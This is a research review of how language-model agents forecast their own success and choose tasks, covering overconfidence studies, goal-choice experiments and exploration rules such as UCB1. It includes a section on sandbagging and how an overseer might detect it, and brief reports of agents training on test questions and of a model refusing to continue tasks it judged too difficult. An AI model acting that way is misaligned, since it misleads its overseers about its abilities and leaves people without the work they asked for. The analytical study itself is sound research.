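### What an overseer can infer

An overseer who sees only the total can expect about 88% as long as the agent keeps choosing tasks the same way. The overseer can't use the total to predict how the agent would do on tasks that somebody else assigned. The total is also a poor way to compare agents, just as success rates are a poor way to compare fertility clinics when some turn away difficult patients. A second agent with an 80% chance of success in both domains would have a record of about 80% whatever it attempted. It would look worse than the first agent but do ten percentage points better on an even mix of tasks from the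 two domains.

Separate figures for each domain help somewhat. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would succeed in two or fewer of five attempts less than 1% of the time, so the overseer can be fairly sure that this agent is worse in its weak domain. But the usual 95% confidence interval for two successes in five attempts extends from 5% to 85%, so the overseer can't tell how much worse. Both calculations assume that the agent would have made five attempts regardless of the results, which isn't true of an agent that leaves after a series of failures. Even the 86 successes in 95 attempts may overstate the agent's ability in its strong domain if it picked the easier tasks there.

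Gill and Qiao (2026), in *Choosing Complexity*, faced this problem in an experiment with 307 students. Each student chose between a simpler task and a more complex one that paid more for success, and attempted only the chosen task. To judge the choices, Gill and Qiao needed each student's chance of success on both tasks, so they fitted a statistical model that accounted for how students had sorted themselves between the tasks. The model estimated that about 75% of choices were the more profitable ones, and that students made mistakes only by choosing the complex task when the simpler one would have paid better. These students therefore overreached, but they made only two choices each, so failure had little chance to discourage them.

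An overseer who can assign tasks doesn't need such a model, because testing the agent on about 100 randomly chosen tasks from the weak domain would measure its success rate there to within about ten percentage points.

### Language models' forecasts of their own success

Several recent studies have asked language models to predict whether they will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) is the most relevant because in one of its three experiments the models also decided which tasks to attempt. The models range from the Llama 3 family of 2024 to GPT 5.1, released in November 2025, so all of them are now more than a year old.

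In the first experiment, the models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems, and separately tried to solve them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most tended to give higher estimates to the problems they solved. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

The second experiment offered each model nine contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract had to solve a Python problem, earning $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed. It learned the result only if it had accepted, and it could see everything that had happened so far. Barkan and colleagues drew the problems from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, adjusting them slightly for the two newest models. They used all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable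 contracts, so accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would average 50 cents per contract.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts as it gained experience. By the fifth contract it accepted about half, the ideal proportion, and its profits rose. GPT 4.1 barely changed its forecasts or decisions, and its profits stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more with experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Every model's average forecast stayed above the true figure of 50%.

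The models that improved did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, since they became only slightly better at telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones. They acted consistently with their forecasts, accepting contracts above some threshold of confidence and declining those below it. They were also averse to risk, so a small fall in confidence made them accept far fewer contracts. Part of the drop may be obedience, because they were instructed to treat failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence and to be "more judicious in the future".

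The third experiment used 499 longer software tasks in which the model worked through many steps and gave a new forecast after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others.

### Estimates made during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models released around the end of 2025 on 100 difficult software tasks. One copy of a model attempted each task, and another copy estimated the attempt's chance of success. The table shows the second copy's average estimates when it had seen a quarter, half or three quarters of the attempt, and when it reviewed the finished work.

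| Model | Quarter | Half | Three quarters | Finished | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Gemini 3 Pro's 77% against an actual 22% is the largest gap for finished work, and before any work began its average estimate was 99%. The exception in the table is Claude Opus 4.5 at the three-quarter mark, where the average estimate was ten points too low. That doubt wasn't much use, because its confidence fell by 46 points on attempts that succeeded and by only 38 on attempts that failed. Seeing a model struggle evidently can produce an underestimate, but a review of the finished work restored the optimism. (Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 points.)

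Newer models still overestimate their own success. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to forecast how well they would do on command-line tasks. On the easier of two test sets, the forecasts were too high by 13 points for GLM-5.2, the strongest of the three, by 22 for Tmax-9B and by 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder set, all three models lowered their forecasts, but their success rates fell further, so the gaps grew by two or three points. Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 88% chance of success on one task and failed all 32 attempts.

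*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models, including versions of GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on household tasks in a simulator that sometimes made an action fail or knocked an object out of the agent's hand. Before starting, the models generally predicted almost complete success. They lowered their predictions as they worked but still overestimated what they had achieved at the end. They often counted a step that had changed nothing as progress, which raised their confidence further.

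### Training a model to expect failure

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), the model states its confidence at every step and training rewards it for accuracy. If it states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and the attempt ends in success (*Y* = 1) or failure (*Y* = 0), the reward is

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

A model maximises this on average by stating its true chance of success. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, in a text game where it carries out household tasks.

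Before training, the model's confidence averaged 48% over all steps, but only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. (It succeeded in about 20% of attempts, but failed attempts were longer and so contributed more steps.) After training, its confidence averaged between 8% and 16%, depending on the version of the reward, and its success rate stayed about the same. Hathidara points out that much of this improvement in calibration came from learning that success is rare, and a model could achieve that part by stating the same low number every time.

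The model also learned something about individual tasks. The 10% of early steps where it was most confident led to success 56% to 66% of the time, compared with 49% before training. It became better at recognising from the first step which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a second text game, it showed some ability to tell such attempts apart early on.

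Training can also improve a model's decisions about whether to attempt a task. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026), models from the Qwen3 and OLMo2 families chose whether to solve a problem themselves or hand it to a stronger system. Language models tend to keep problems they can't solve. After reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 made the right choice on 88% of mathematics problems, and its ability to solve them did not decline.

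### Underestimates predicted, overestimates found

The hot stove effect should make an agent underestimate its ability in the domains it avoids. But nearly all the estimates in these studies are too high, and Suvarna and colleagues found the largest overestimates on the harder tasks. The argument would therefore be wrong as a description of what language models currently believe about their abilities.

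However, most of these studies don't test the mechanism, which requires an agent that chooses its tasks, sees how they turn out and remembers the results. In the one-off forecasts, the researchers assigned every task, and the model started each one with no record of the others. Its forecasts therefore reflected expectations it acquired in training, and failing one task could not have lowered its forecast for the next.

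The contract experiment has all three ingredients, but only for nine rounds. A model that accepted every contract would have seen about four successes and four failures before the last one. Suppose an agent starts out expecting 80% success, as firmly as if it had already succeeded in eight of ten attempts. Those results would lower its estimate only to 67%, still well above the true 50%.

An optimistic agent can give up on a domain while still overestimating its ability there. Suppose it has an alternative that succeeds 60% of the time, and switches permanently when its estimate for the original domain drops below that. If its true success rate in the original domain is 50%, it is certain to switch eventually, with an estimate between 56% and 60%, which is too high. An agent with a true rate of 70% has a 13% chance of switching, and its estimate when it does will be in the same range, which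 is too low.

There are signs that language models react more strongly to failure when they can see it or have stored a lesson from it. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a test of agents that use many software tools, found that agents assume too readily that things are in order, but also abandon tasks after temporary errors that they could have overcome by retrying. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that lessons from past failures did harm when they stayed visible to an agent that was not facing the same failure. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a mistaken rule in an agent's memory can shape its next attempts, from which the agent then draws the same rule again. The island agent, whose notes wrongly recorded that it could not reliably stack blocks, shows how such a rule can hurt performance.

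An agent's lower estimate of its ability after failure may also be partly correct. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers inserted failed actions into an agent's history mid-task, without changing its situation or the number of moves it had left. One to three insertions lowered its chance of success by 4 to 9 percentage points. Neutral text of the same length also lowered it, but the failures did so by 2 to 4 points more. An agent with failures in its history may therefore perform slightly worse than one without them.

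Too little experience of failure isn't the whole explanation, though. Hathidara also trained a control version of the model, which was rewarded for success and for stating its confidence in the right format, but not for getting the confidence right. Each version made 2,880 attempts over 120 rounds of training, with six attempts at each of four tasks per round. The control version's confidence was as inaccurate afterwards as before. GPT 4.1 also doesn't fit the argument, because it goes on accepting contracts after repeated failures instead of retreating.

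More evidence of this kind, from agents that keep their memory and choose freely over hundreds of tasks, would count heavily against the argument. The argument would also be much weaker if a randomly assigned early failure had no lasting effect on what an agent attempted or on its estimate of its chances. The contract experiment could provide a first look at this, since half of its 512 sequences begin with an unsolvable problem and half with a solvable one, but the published averages combine the two groups.

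### Avoiding a task to protect a self-image

People sometimes avoid a task because they would rather not find out how good they are. *Ego Utility, Overconfidence, and Task Choice* (Köszegi, 2006) models someone who enjoys believing she is good enough for an ambitious task, such as running a record shop instead of working in one. She follows the rules of probability and can gather as much free information about her ability as she likes before deciding.

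People can become overconfident through their choice of when to stop gathering evidence about their ability. In a simplified model, half of all people are able and succeed on 80% of trial tasks, while the other half succeed on 20%. Each person keeps trying until they think they are probably able, which happens as soon as their successes outnumber their failures. Every able person eventually reaches that point, and so does a quarter of the others. As a result, 62.5% of people think they are probably able, although only 50% are. Each of them puts the probability at 80%, and 80% of them are right, so nobody has made an error of reasoning. By contrast, Denrell's Bayesian learners take more samples after good news, and most of them end up too pessimistic, although their beliefs are right on average.

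The ambitious task then threatens this agreeable belief, because in the central version of the model only that task reveals ability. Someone who is fairly confident of her ability but not certain may decline it even though she thinks it would pay better. Köszegi proves that as self-image matters more, overconfidence increases and the chance of attempting the ambitious task falls towards zero. If she does try it and is disappointed, she may persist at a loss, hoping that a success will restore her opinion of herself.

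Self-image protection and the hot stove effect can both keep someone away from a task they could do, but there are ways to tell them apart. Someone protecting her self-image thinks she would probably succeed, and may refuse free information about her ability. An agent put off by early failures thinks it would do badly and has no reason to refuse it. Higher stakes also tend to bring someone protecting her self-image back to the task, because she gives up more by avoiding it, whereas a greedy agent makes the same choice even if every reward is ten times as large.

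Avoiding tasks despite high confidence doesn't prove that an ego is involved. In the contract experiment, the models sometimes declined contracts they thought they would probably complete. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, and the instructions had told the models to decline anything they were not confident about. Köszegi's mechanism also wouldn't explain forecasts like 77% when the actual figure was 22%, because if people start with accurate beliefs, it leaves their estimates of their ability correct on average.

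### Deliberate underperformance

An AI system might also deliberately aim for a score below its true ability on an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. Such a system hides a skill it believes it has, whereas an agent misled by its own record sincerely reports a low estimate of its ability.

Barkan and colleagues point out that a system needs accurate self-knowledge to sandbag precisely. Suppose a system's true success rate is 60%, it believes the rate is 90%, and it wants to score 50%. It would try on five ninths of the tasks, deliberately fail the rest, and score 33%. A score that far below what the system can do is easier for an overseer to notice.

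Assigning tasks in the weak domain would help distinguish the two explanations. The agent with two successes in five attempts would predict 40% and then succeed about half the time. A sandbagging system would keep failing as long as it had a reason to look weak and knew someone was testing it.

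## Whether language-model agents choose goals by past success

The agents in the examples so far follow a greedy rule because somebody wrote it for them. A language-model agent usually has no written rule for choosing goals. It generates goals the same way it generates any other text, so researchers have to observe its choices to learn how it makes them. The argument consists of three claims about such an agent: it returns to what has worked (choice by success), it stays away from what has failed (avoidance after failure), and as a result it remains weaker in the areas it avoids (a lasting gap). Each existing experiment tests one or two of these claims, often on models that are now a year or more old.

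### Six potions

The most direct test is the potion game from Molinaro and colleagues. Each potion takes either two or four ingredients from a set of four. Order matters, so a two-ingredient potion has 12 possible recipes and a four-ingredient one has 24. Players first make 12 practice attempts at assigned potions, then make 144 free choices, and finally take an unannounced test. They see the result of every attempt until the test.

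The researchers compared 175 people with 50 runs of each of five models. One of these, Centaur, is a language model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. The last column of the table gives the average score on the final test of the potions players could have practised.

| Player | Successful attempts | Turns repeating the previous potion | Choices of two-ingredient potions | Test score |
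|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 54% | 61% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 53% | 62% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 93% | 93% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 94% | 88% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 93% | 62% | 16% |
| Centaur | 26% | 35% | 63% | 17% |

People tended to work out the recipes gradually and then rehearse them in rotation. GPT-5 nearly followed a greedy rule. In at least half of its runs, it succeeded on all 144 turns. A first guess at an unknown recipe works at most one time in 12, so nearly all of these runs must have started with a potion that had already worked in the practice attempts. GPT-5 then made the same potion until the test, where it typically scored 17%, or one potion in six.

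This is good evidence of choosing goals by past success, and it also shows a gap at the end of the game. GPT-5 could have closed some of that gap by trying the 12 recipes for another two-ingredient potion one after another, which would have led to only five or six failures on average, out of 144 turns.

The game is less informative about avoidance after failure. GPT-5 may have neglected the other potions because its practice attempts at them failed, or because it already had one that worked. Its low expectations were also correct at first, since an unfamiliar recipe fails at least 11 times in 12. This makes its position more like a competence trap than the hot stove effect. And because nobody had told the models about the test, an agent whose only goal was to make potions lost nothing by repeating one.

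GPT-5's preference for two-ingredient potions could come from repeating its first success, without a separate preference for easy goals. A player is twice as likely to find a two-ingredient recipe by chance, so an agent that repeats its first success will usually make two-ingredient potions.

The pattern persisted when the experiment was changed. When GPT-5 reasoned before each answer, its success rate rose to 99% and it repeated the previous potion on 98% of turns, but it still scored only 32% on the test. Telling it to act like a human participant changed very little. It behaved the same way when skills to learn replaced the potions.

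Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest exception. It learned nearly every recipe, and when it reasoned first, it repeated potions less often than people did and scored 100% on the test. So a language model given the same instructions and record as GPT-5 doesn't have to choose goals the way GPT-5 did. Centaur moved between potions more than people did but learned few of them, so variety alone isn't enough to learn the recipes.

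### Hiring from groups with no real differences

Models also choose by past success when they choose among people. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had models play a hiring game from psychology. The player advises the mayor of an imaginary city whose residents come from four villages. In each of 40 rounds, one job is vacant and each village has one applicant. The player recommends an applicant and learns whether the hire succeeded. The jobs cover four kinds of work, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Every applicant has a 90% chance of succeeding at every job, but the player doesn't know this.

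The researchers measured how concentrated each group was in its own kind of work. Their scale runs from 0, when every group gets an even spread of jobs, to 2, when each group does only one kind. Random assignment scores about 0.25, because 40 hires rarely divide evenly. People scored 0.84. The leading models of the time averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. Newer and larger models separated the groups more than their predecessors did, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku.

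The jobs for which the models recommended each group varied widely from run to run, which suggests that the models were responding to early results rather than to associations with the invented names. If a doctor from Tufa does well, for example, the model recommends another.

A model that repeats whatever works should explore more when success is rarer. Wu and colleagues repeated the game with a 10% chance of success. With about ten vacancies for each kind of work, a player would have a 35% chance of never seeing a success in a given kind, and so would have little reason to settle. Most models did explore more, and the groups became less separated, especially when the models reasoned before answering. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.31 with reasoning but still 1.23 without it, so some of its behaviour must have another cause.

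Rewarding variety reduced the models' bias most. The researchers added a bonus of one point for the first hire from a group into a kind of work, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. The bonus was large, since a successful hire was worth one point. Almost every model then spread the jobs more evenly than random assignment would, although Gemini remained biased. Asking the models to be fair, or describing the city as one that values diversity, helped less. Making their output more random had no significant effect on three of the four models tested.

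The bonus changed what the models were rewarded for, so this result shows that they can explore when exploration earns points, not that they would explore in order to learn. If the groups actually differed in success rates, the same bonus could reduce the number of successful hires.

In another version, the models placed refugees in cities, and the scores fell when the models had more information about each person. Adding age and education lowered the score by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. As in the bee experiments, what the learner concludes from a result depends on which feature it attributes the result to.

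The hiring game tests whether a model chooses by past success, but the model is judging other people's abilities, not its own. Hiring a doctor from Tufa doesn't make the model better at medicine, and the result doesn't affect how it assesses itself. The game also doesn't isolate avoidance after failure, since a group can miss out on a kind of work it has never failed at because another group succeeded there first. All applicants are equally good, so the model's narrow choices harm the applicants without reducing its own success.

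### Agents that stay with what fails

In the potion game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nearly the opposite of what the argument predicts. In a typical run it chose the first potion on the list almost every time and never once made it. No potion has more than 24 possible recipes, so it must have spent most of its 144 turns on recipes it had already seen fail. Its answers were valid, so the failures didn't come from an inability to follow the format. In the identically structured version about learning skills, it succeeded on 45% of attempts, though it still repeated its previous goal 96% of the time.

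Under a greedy rule, an agent that has failed at everything could keep trying the same potion, since its running success rates would all be zero. But an agent that lowered its estimate of success with a potion after each failure would soon have tried another.

Molinaro and colleagues also tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, which played the original game through a web page, as people had. It tended to choose the same potions and recipes again whether or not they had worked. It succeeded on 27% of attempts on average, but had no successes in at least half of its runs. This suggests that GPT-5's tendency to choose goals it had succeeded at doesn't carry over reliably to later models. The comparison is imperfect, though, because GPT-5 had played a text version.

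A separate game in the same paper measures persistence when a goal becomes less attractive. The player fills fishing nets, each with one kind of animal, and scores a point for every full net. Offers of crab, octopus and fish change from turn to turn, and switching to another animal loses the net's contents. An ideal player would score zero on the paper's measure of excess persistence. People averaged 3.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 2.5 and GPT-5 averaged 4.6, so all three kept the same goal too long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never switched in 30 of its 40 runs and switched once in each of the other ten. Centaur was the only model that abandoned goals too early.

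Such repetition may occur partly because language models tend to copy text in their context. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied this in six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). Each model saw a task with a failed action, either a software tool call or an attempt to repair a program, and the error message. Gumaan compared how likely each model was to write exactly the same action before and after seeing the failure.

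The failure made repetition more likely in every model. Among four candidate actions, the average probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%. When the models wrote out their most likely next action, they reproduced the failed one exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none beforehand.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not report success or failure. The mere presence of the action in the text accounted for 83% of the effect. The error message had little influence, and for program repair it slightly reduced the effect. So the models were not simply failing to understand that something had gone wrong. Telling the models not to repeat the action didn't help, but replacing the action's exact wording with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

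These results are evidence against the idea that agents avoid single actions that have failed, but they don't show how an agent chooses its next task. An agent might try the same bad command ten times, run out of time, and then write in its notes that the task is beyond it. Such notes may not repeat the command, so the agent is much less likely to copy it later, but they keep the discouraging conclusion. The island agent that wrongly dismissed the block-placing command in its notes had a record like this.

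The copying effect was also weaker in the larger of Gumaan's models, all of which are tiny by current standards. Much larger models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, can also repeat failures, but nobody has shown that they do so for the same reason.

### Settling on one strategy

An agent can also neglect an option it has never tried. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,338 runs in which AI agents had ten hours to improve a small language model. This work is called post-training because the model has already learned to predict text. The researchers distinguished an agent's strategy from the details of carrying it out. Strategy covered the training method, the source of the data and the order of the stages.

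The agents fixed errors, adjusted settings and raised the small models' scores on all seven benchmarks. But they changed strategy in only 2.1% of steps from one training run to the next (74 of 3,557).

The agents' initial strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. In 72% of the runs where the researchers could identify the initial strategy, Claude Code began by adjusting all of the small model's parameters on example answers. In 90% of such runs, Codex CLI began with a method that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of parameters. Since the agents made these choices before they had any results, past success within the run cannot explain them.

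Fixing on a strategy also differs from avoiding a domain because the goal stays the same. A self-directed agent that gives up climbing switches to a different goal, while these agents kept pursuing their assigned goal by the same means, even when the results were poor. On AIME 2025, a set of difficult mathematics problems, final scores were close to zero, but Claude Code changed strategy in only 11% of steps, and the other two agents changed less often.

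Poor results may have somewhat influenced when the agents changed strategy. Claude Code changed strategy in about 11% of steps on the two benchmarks where it scored lowest, AIME and a writing test, and in 2.3% of steps on the other five. Codex CLI made 14 of its 15 strategy changes on the same two benchmarks. However, the benchmarks use different scoring scales, and the writing test suits a second stage of training on preferred and rejected answers, so the agents may have been responding to the kind of task rather than to failure.

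In strategy lock-in, as in the argument, the agent lacks evidence about options it hasn't tried. To test whether better information would help, Lim and colleagues gave Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, a journal of its experiments, a library of advice and a second agent to review its results. Its scores improved substantially. In one run per benchmark, the researchers tracked the reviewer's suggestions. The agent adopted all 22 about details and none of the 21 about strategy. On one programming benchmark, the reviewer recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 reviews. The agent wrote the necessary program but never ran it, and instead trained 14 variants of its original approach.

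A person could break the lock-in, though the timing mattered. When a human reviewer changed the plan before training began, the agent adopted the new strategy but then became stuck in it, even repeating attempts listed as failures in its journal. The researchers also copied one run on each of three benchmarks partway through and told the agent to switch to a named alternative. All three copies beat the original runs, by up to 17 percentage points. When the agent was only asked to reconsider, it reaffirmed its existing strategy every time.

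The mid-run experiment comes closest to showing a lasting gap because it compares the neglected option with the familiar one from the same starting point. But there were only three such comparisons, and the researchers chose both when to switch and which alternative to use. The results show that a better option was available in those runs, but they don't show that agents generally do worse by staying with the familiar one.

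The study doesn't cover the newest models well. Lim and colleagues tried Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 but settled on Opus 4.6 because the newer models either gave very variable results or trained on the test questions.

### Familiar tasks from the start

Agents that invent their own tasks also choose familiar ones, but they often start doing so before they have had a chance to fail. When Nachkov and colleagues let a Qwen3-4B agent choose its own tasks, it built a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker, and several programs for recognising square and perfect numbers. The researchers point out that these exercises are common in the text that language models learn from.

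The agent solved its own tasks very well, but the researchers did not find that it had tried harder projects and retreated from them. When a person asked for something more novel, it adjusted its next task sensibly but failed to save the request, so later runs did not benefit. A tendency to choose familiar exercises and a poor memory are enough to produce this behaviour, even if the agent never estimates its success.

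In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) measured how varied models' proposed tasks are before any are attempted. They asked several models for 1,000 tasks each, without giving examples, and applied the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds a collection contains. DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, both higher than Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2. A standard collection of only 175 example tasks scored 20.0. Drawing examples from that whole collection raised the generated tasks' score to 29.1, so a model can propose a wider range of tasks than it does without examples.

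This experiment tests none of the three claims directly, because the models did not attempt their tasks or see any results. It shows that an agent may begin with narrow goals even if it later chooses among them sensibly. An observer who sees only a long series of similar tasks could easily, but wrongly, conclude that the agent is avoiding areas where it failed.

In self-play, where a model trains on tasks it sets itself, past results can narrow the range of tasks further. Yu and colleagues describe how the task-proposing part of the system drifts towards problems the model has already mastered, so the model's success rate stays high while it learns less and less. Such a system would be choosing tasks by past success and leaving a lasting gap in its abilities.

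A mathematics model's average score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 over three rounds of training on its own answers, but further rounds brought little or no improvement. The researchers attribute this to errors accumulating in the answers, so the result doesn't show that a narrow choice of problems caused the levelling-off.

### Easy tasks and hard ones

If language models preferred easy tasks, they could neglect hard ones without having learned from failure. The evidence for such a preference is mixed. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 weakly preferred easier tasks, but some of its later models lean the other way. *Task Preferences*, a summary of the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model chose between pairs drawn from 3,600 tasks. Its preferences rose with difficulty more than those of any other model tested, and it also favoured complex tasks that let it explore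 independently. Anthropic described it as its most capable frontier model to date, so this was not a weak model choosing hard tasks out of ignorance.

*fable and mythos model welfare* reports that the newer Mythos 5 showed the strongest preference yet for difficult, creative and beneficial tasks, but that Opus 4.8 had not shared this preference. These findings count against a general preference for easy tasks. An agent that still preferred difficult tasks while working would sometimes choose a domain despite a low success estimate, which a greedy rule forbids.

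Expecting to fail may matter more than a task's difficulty. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate sessions, the models chose between two tasks and did the one they chose. When a model saw the same pair twice and chose the same task both times, it had rated that task an average of 12 points higher than the other.

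The researchers also asked for ratings of interest, challenge, value, mastery and fear. Ratings of challenge, interest and value went together, while mastery and a lack of fear formed a second group. Both groups helped predict overall motivation, the first more strongly. So a model can rate a task as more attractive because the task is challenging and less attractive because it rates its own ability as low.

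When Nahum and colleagues told the models that a task was "likely too difficult" and that effort would make no real difference, the models strongly avoided it. This is what we would expect if they chose tasks by expected success. But they may instead have taken the remark about effort as a hint from the person setting the task and followed it. The expectation of failure also came from the researchers, whereas the argument concerns expectations that an agent forms from its own results.

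A model that prefers difficult tasks may still abandon them. *Model Welfare Assessment*, another summary of the Mythos Preview tests, mentions several reports of the model saying tasks were too difficult and refusing to continue. These reports are the closest the Anthropic material comes to showing avoidance after failure, but they are scattered and concern tasks that people had assigned. The preference tests cannot show whether such episodes would affect the model's later choices, because the model chose between task descriptions and was not responding to a record of its own attempts.

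## Goal-selection rules that bring an agent back to its weak domains

An agent can choose goals by rules other than past success, and several of these lead it back to domains it has abandoned. All of these rules share a drawback, which is that the agent has to attempt tasks it expects to fail, and it often does fail them.

### Occasional random choice

The simplest remedy is to follow a greedy rule most of the time and pick a domain at random otherwise. If the builder with two failed climbs picks at random on a tenth of its turns, half of those picks will be climbs, so it will climb about once every 20 turns. Its estimated success rate for climbing will then gradually rise from zero towards the true rate of 60%, much as the bias faded in the simulations by Nie and colleagues.

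But random choice doesn't depend on what the agent already knows. The agent tries climbing as often after a thousand attempts as after two, even if they all failed. Random choice also spreads attempts thinly. With 50 domains instead of two, an abandoned domain would get one attempt in 500. That may eventually correct a false belief, but it provides very little practice.

### A bonus for uncertainty

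An agent can explore more efficiently by favouring the domains it knows least about. The best-known way to do this is the upper-confidence-bound rule, which Lai and Robbins developed in the 1980s. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) gives the formula for a simple version called UCB1. The agent tries every domain once, and from then on chooses the domain with the highest value of

*s*/*n* + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

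where *s* is its number of successes in that domain, *n* is its number of attempts there, *t* is its number of attempts in all domains together, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term is the success estimate and the second is the bonus. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the idea behind such bonuses: each is large enough that the true success rate very probably lies below the total. The agent therefore treats each domain as if it were about as good as the evidence allows.

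The table applies the formula to the builder, first with its original record and then after four more building tasks, three of them successful.

| Building record | Climbing record | Value for building | Value for climbing | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 1.70 | 1.34 | Building |
| 6 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 1.51 | 1.52 | Climbing |

The climbing estimate is zero in both rows, but the bonus for climbing has grown because *t* rose from 6 to 10 while *n* stayed at 2. The bonus for building has shrunk because the agent has done twice as many building tasks. A greedy agent with this record would never climb again, whereas this one climbs after four more building tasks. If the third climb also fails, it will build about seven more times before trying a fourth.

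The bonus for a neglected domain keeps growing, though more and more slowly, so no run of failures can make the agent abandon the domain permanently. *Extended UCB Policies for Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2011) notes that each option needs a number of tries proportional to the logarithm of *t*, and that the bonus forces the agent to make them.

How much an agent loses by returning to a neglected domain depends on its true success rate there. The next table compares UCB1 with choosing at random on a tenth of turns, for an agent that succeeds at building 75% of the time. Losses are relative to building every time. The UCB1 figures are approximate because they are calculated as if the agent's averages equaled its true success rates.

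| True success rate at climbing | Rule | Climbs in 1,000 attempts | Successes lost | Climbs in 10,000 attempts | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Random choice | 50 | 38 | 500 | 375 |
| 0% | UCB1 | 18 | 14 | 29 | 22 |
| 60% | Random choice | 50 | 8 | 500 | 75 |
| 60% | UCB1 | 180 | 27 | 490 | 74 |

UCB1 soon rarely tries a hopeless domain. It makes far more attempts in a domain that is nearly as good as the favourite, because telling the two apart takes a lot of evidence. When the true success rate at climbing is 60%, UCB1 therefore performs worse than random choice over 1,000 attempts. The two perform about equally over 10,000 attempts, and UCB1 performs better over longer runs.

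The bonus corrects false beliefs, and any skill the agent gains is a by-product. Suppose climbing takes 50 tries before the first success. By the formula, the builder would make its fiftieth climb only after more than a million attempts in total. It would treat each failed climb as further evidence that climbing is not worth its time, even though each one brought it closer to succeeding.

### Learning progress

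Learning progress addresses this by looking at how success rates change instead of how high they are. Ideally, the agent would know how much its success rate on a goal would rise if it practised some more. It can't observe that in advance, so most systems use the recent past instead:

progress on a goal = success rate now − success rate some time ago

Suppose an agent that chooses goals by recent progress succeeded in 15 of its last 20 building tasks and in 15 of the 20 before that, while its climbing improved from two successes in ten to five in ten. Its success rate rose by 30 percentage points in climbing and not at all in building, so it chooses climbing, although it still succeeds more often at building. Once its climbing stops improving, it moves on. This rule counters the competence trap because being good at something is no longer a reason to keep doing it. It also keeps the agent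 from endlessly practicing impossible tasks, which show no progress either.

Many systems measure progress as the absolute value of the change in performance, so that a decline counts as much as an improvement. Suppose the agent's success rate at building falls from 80% to 50% while it concentrates on climbing. Without the absolute value, its progress on building is −30 points, lower than for a task it can't do at all, and a rule that favours positive progress would keep it away from building. With the absolute value, the same decline sends it back to practise. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) argues that this also fits human behaviour better. It cites an experiment in which exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within a few trials after the task changed, then gradually fell back.

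An agent that selects goals by learning progress overlooks goals it doesn't attempt. The builder's success rate at climbing was zero and still is, so its progress is zero, the same as for an impossible task. An agent that updates its estimates only through practice also can't notice that it is forgetting a domain it has abandoned. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, point out that past progress gives no basis for choosing among tasks on which the agent has made none. The usual fix is to choose some goals at random, which brings back the drawbacks of random choice.

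Measured progress is also noisy. If an agent compares its last ten attempts with the ten before, and its true success rate stays at 60%, the two measured rates will still differ by about 17 percentage points on average. An agent that chooses goals by the absolute value of this difference can therefore keep practising a task where its ability isn't changing.

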